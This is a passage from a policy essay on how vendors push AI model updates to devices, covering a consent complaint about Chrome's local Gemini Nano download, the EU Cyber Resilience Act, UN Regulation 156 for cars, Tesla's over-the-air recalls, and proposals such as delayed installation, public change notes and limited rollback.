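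Taken literally, though, Hanff's argument could also require a consent prompt for some small security files, unless they fit the exception. While Chrome was unpacking the model on his Mac, for example, it also unpacked an updated list of revoked website certificates, which helps protect users from impostor sites. People who see many consent prompts will probably stop reading them.

Hanff's arguments under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, are less direct. The GDPR governs personal data, and a file of weights that is the same for millions of people is not information about any of them. He relies instead on the hardware measurements that Chrome takes on each computer to decide who gets the model, and on the private text that the model may later process.

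These legal conclusions are Hanff's professional opinion. Malwarebytes' *Google Chrome's silent 4GB AI download problem* (2026), which was sympathetic to his complaint, noted that courts had not tested them.

### A promise disappears from the settings

Days after Hanff's first post, Chrome users noticed that Google had changed the description of the off switch. In version 147, the settings page said that AI models run on the device "without sending your data to Google servers". Google removed those words in version 148, and heise online's *Chrome* confirmed the change on one of the outlet's own Macs. heise could not establish the reason, but suggested that Google might want to combine the local model with its servers or might be preparing to let websites use the model.

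Hanff saw only three plausible explanations: the promise had been false, it was about to become false, or Google's lawyers no longer wanted to defend it. A more innocent possibility is that the old promise was too broad, even if Chrome itself sent nothing. If a website can send text to the local model and read the answer, it can pass that answer to its own servers, and some websites belong to Google. No evidence in the dispute shows that the model had been sending users' data to Google.

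The deleted words could still matter legally. Hanff cites the EU's ban on misleading commercial practices and a similar American law, which can both apply when a company makes a false claim that affects a customer's decision. His case would be strong if the promise was untrue while Chrome displayed it, and much weaker if Google only removed a true statement. He also invokes the Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from using interface design to evade their duties under it. That argument works only if Google was evading a specific duty, and the one he names concerns combining personal data from different services.

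Google revised its help page on the model that summer, three months after the dispute began. In August, *Google quietly rewrote Chrome's AI documentation with important answers* (Mehrotra, 2026) reported that the page now explained the download requirements. According to Android Authority, the page now also warned that only the switch prevents further downloads, and that deleting the files does not.

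In October Hanff added that about 30 of 100 leading English-language content sites were using Chrome's AI interface to track visitors, for Google's advertising, or both, without the consent that EU law requires. This claim is also his own. A site can trigger the model's download, so if he is right, some people may have the model because a website was tracking them.

Hanff wants Google to ask before the first download, or to wait until someone uses an AI feature and treat that as consent. He also wants Chrome to list its models in the settings and to leave a model deleted once a user removes it. These changes would give people control over whether they get the model. But Hanff does not ask for a choice between versions or a way to return to an earlier one, so the changes would do little for someone who agreed to one version and later received another.

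### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) addresses later updates more fully. It covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU. Even a free browser can be covered, because the Act counts software as commercial if its maker uses it to earn money from other services.

The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but most of its duties apply only from 11 December 2027. From then on, makers must be able to fix security flaws through updates, which should install automatically by default where that suits the product. Annex I also requires "a clear and easy-to-use opt-out mechanism", notice of available updates, and an option to postpone them temporarily. Products sold before 11 December 2027 are largely exempt unless the maker substantially modifies them afterwards.

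The Act's introduction goes a little further and suggests that users should be able to approve downloading and installing a security update as a final step. Introductions to EU laws guide their interpretation but do not create duties, so owners can rely more safely on the opt-out and postponement.

Makers must also deliver security updates separately from new features where this is technically feasible. According to the introduction, nobody should have to install new functions just to get security fixes. Under Apple's arrangement, an owner who declines a new language model also misses the security fixes in the same release, which seems hard to reconcile with that aim. Apple already downloads some of the model's files separately, so it would have trouble arguing that separation is impossible.

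The Act does very little to help owners roll back an update. A product must allow a reset to its original state, but a factory reset on a phone normally erases the owner's data and keeps the current software. Makers may, but need not, run public archives of old versions, and those that do must warn users about the risks of unsupported software. After a substantial change to a program, makers may limit fixes for flaws to the newest version if existing users can move to it free of charge. They could therefore lawfully stop supporting an old model that an owner has kept.

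The Act's reporting rules already apply. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents to the authorities, with a first warning within 24 hours. The Act gives the example of an attacker who gets malicious code into the channel that delivers security updates, as happened at SolarWinds. Makers must also inform their users.

This duty would not necessarily expose a compelled update, because it is aimed at attacks and the Act leaves national security to the member states. The Act tells authorities to consider whether a maker's home country could force the maker to help with espionage. That is a reason to distrust a supplier in advance, but it does not help an owner find out about an order already given.

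### Is a new model a security update or a feature?

The duty to separate security updates from feature updates can be met only if someone can tell them apart. For ordinary code this is often easy. For example, a fix for a crash caused by a malformed picture is a security update, while new emoji are a feature update.

A new version of Gemini Nano could be both a security update and a change of function. Suppose it recognises a recent type of scam, resists hidden instructions in web pages better than the old version did, and writes summaries in a different style. The resistance to hidden instructions is the clearest security fix, because it closes a weakness in the product that an attacker could exploit. The scam recognition is less clear, because a detector that misses a new trick has become less useful but doesn't let an attacker into the phone. The new summary style is a change of function.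 The vendor can't ship one of these changes without the others, because all three come from the same training and are spread across the same weights.

A vendor can often fix a security flaw without replacing the base model, which weakens any argument that separating security updates from functionality updates is not technically feasible for weights. Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Security Updates vs Functionality Updates* summarises European Commission guidance that remedies for a flaw can include workarounds, different settings and later updates, depending on the risk. For example, a vendor could block a newly discovered type of hidden instruction with a filter or a small adapter, and offer the new base model separately. The filter might work less well than retraining, and the vendor would have to test it with both the old and new models.

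If a vendor calls a new model a security update, the vendor must release it without delay, send users an explanatory message and keep the update available for at least ten years. Keeping it available would help researchers, who may now have only days to copy an old model from an Android phone. If the vendor calls the model a feature, it avoids these duties but has a weaker reason to install the model without asking users.

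The most sensible reading is probably that a model update counts as a security update only to the extent that it fixes a weakness the vendor can name. Otherwise, almost any new model could qualify, since vendors can usually claim that the latest one is a bit safer.

### What carmakers have to disclose

Car owners get more information about updates than phone owners do, because governments approve vehicles before they go on sale. Without rules on updates, a carmaker could obtain approval for one set of software and replace it the following month. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, said UN Regulation 156 aims to keep a vehicle's software in line with its approval after the sale, when manufacturers want to add functions such as driver assistance. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156* lists 61 parties to the regulation. The regulation has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022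 and to all new vehicles since July 2024, according to the software company itemis. The United States and China have their own rules.

UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers to be able to tell the user, before an over-the-air update, what the update is for and how it changes the vehicle's functions. Afterwards, they must be able to tell the user whether it succeeded and what it changed. Microsoft's one-line notes about "improvements" to its AI components would probably not satisfy a similar rule.

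The carmaker must also keep records that would be very useful for detecting a targeted update. They include each update's purpose, the vehicles it is meant for, and a register of the approved systems' software versions before and after the update, with data for checking that the files are intact. Authorities can ask for the register and the list of vehicles, but ordinary owners can't. Anyone with the right equipment can still read a software identification number from the car's standard diagnostic port.

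The carmaker has to change that number only if an update requires a new or extended approval, so a driver-assistance model could get new weights while the number stayed the same. An August 2025 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025), would update the rules on these numbers. GlobalAutoRegs reports that governments have since adopted it by 42 votes to none.

Regulation 156 doesn't require the owner's consent to an update. If an update fails or is interrupted, the carmaker must either restore the old software or put the vehicle into a safe state. If an update installs correctly but the owner dislikes how the car now drives, the regulation provides no remedy.

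In China, carmakers must register over-the-air updates with the industry ministry before delivering them. The ministry and the market regulator tightened supervision of driver assistance in a joint notice in February 2025. A carmaker that uses an update to fix a defect must follow the recall rules. A mandatory standard for software updates has applied to newly approved vehicle types since January 2026. Registration makes it harder for a carmaker to change a car's behaviour unannounced. It also lets officials know about updates in advance, much as India's proposal for smartphones would.

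### Tesla's recalls

The American recall system shows how a government can openly get a company to change a model's behaviour. Carmakers must report safety defects, even those they can correct remotely, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. In 2021 NHTSA asked Tesla why it had not filed a recall when it sent out an update that helped its cars detect emergency vehicles' lights. Tesla then carried out three large recalls of its driving software by over-the-air update.

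| Recall | Vehicles | Published defect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early 2022** | 53,822 | Cars with the test version of Full Self-Driving could roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour | An update that disabled the behaviour |
| **February 2023** | 362,758 | The same system could go straight ahead from a turn-only lane, fail to stop fully at a stop sign, or react too little to a change in the speed limit | An update to how the system handled these situations |
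| **December 2023** | 2,031,220 | The checks on drivers using Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, might not prevent misuse | An update with more alerts and checks, and suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored them |

In each case, owners, journalists and competitors could read what was wrong, how many cars had the problem and what Tesla would change. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis in both 2023 recalls but carried them out, and its disagreement is on the public record. The public gets none of this information from a secret notice like the one Britain gave Apple.

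The recall system mainly acts after an update has been released. Tesla introduced the rolling stops by software update in 2020, and American law did not require it to get approval first. The public learned the details from a recall report more than a year later. A recall report doesn't let outsiders check the new software, so they have to judge the fix by how the cars drive.

The December 2023 recall shows how a right to refuse can cause harm. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, after further crashes involving cars that had received it. NHTSA was concerned partly because owners had to opt in to some of the remedy and drivers could easily reverse it. A driver who turns off a safety check endangers pedestrians and other drivers, who have no say, whereas a phone owner who keeps an old model for summarising messages mostly takes the risk alone.

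### The cost of refusing

A right to refuse all updates would leave most owners of phones and computers worse off, because known flaws left unpatched are a more common danger than abusive updates. It may leave journalists and dissidents worse off too. They have more reason than most to fear a targeted update, but the governments that might order one can also buy spyware that exploits unpatched phones.

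The balance is better if the right covers only the model. Someone who keeps last year's weights but installs every update to the program that runs them would still get the fixes for most flaws that let attackers take over a device. They would lose some protection against new scams and hidden instructions. This supports separating security fixes from all other updates, as the Cyber Resilience Act requires where feasible. But the vendor decides which stream an update belongs to. An intruder, or a vendor acting under an order, would choose the security stream because fewer people refuse it.

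**Delayed installation** gives other people time to discover a bad update. The attacks on ordinary software described earlier provide a rough test of a seven-day wait. It would have protected users from the malicious LiteLLM and Mistral packages, which were available for only a few hours, and barely from the malicious Amazon Q package, which Amazon replaced after a week. It would not have stopped the SolarWinds, ASUS and Notepad++ attacks, which went on for months. Nor would it stop a malicious update sent to one person, because nobody else would have a copy to examine.

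Waiting to install an update helps only if other people install it first. If everybody waited seven days, problems that appear only in everyday use would emerge a week later. Vendors already use the first recipients of staged rollouts to find such problems, usually without asking them. Waiting is riskiest for security fixes. Briefly delaying new weights, but not urgent code fixes, would avoid most of that risk.

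**Public change notes** leave no security holes open and take little effort to write. A note could list the weights, adapters and filters that changed, the hash of each file, and the behaviour the vendor meant to alter. A vendor could omit a change it wanted to hide. But a specific note, unlike a vague one such as "Includes improvements", gives researchers something to test, and a false note could expose the vendor to the consumer-protection laws that Hanff cites.

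Unlike these measures, **limited rollback** would give an owner the old model back. Vendors would keep the previous model available for, say, six months, and withdraw it earlier only for a security flaw that they named. An owner who distrusts an update could then run the two versions side by side. The extra testing seems affordable for companies that already maintain several variants for different hardware.
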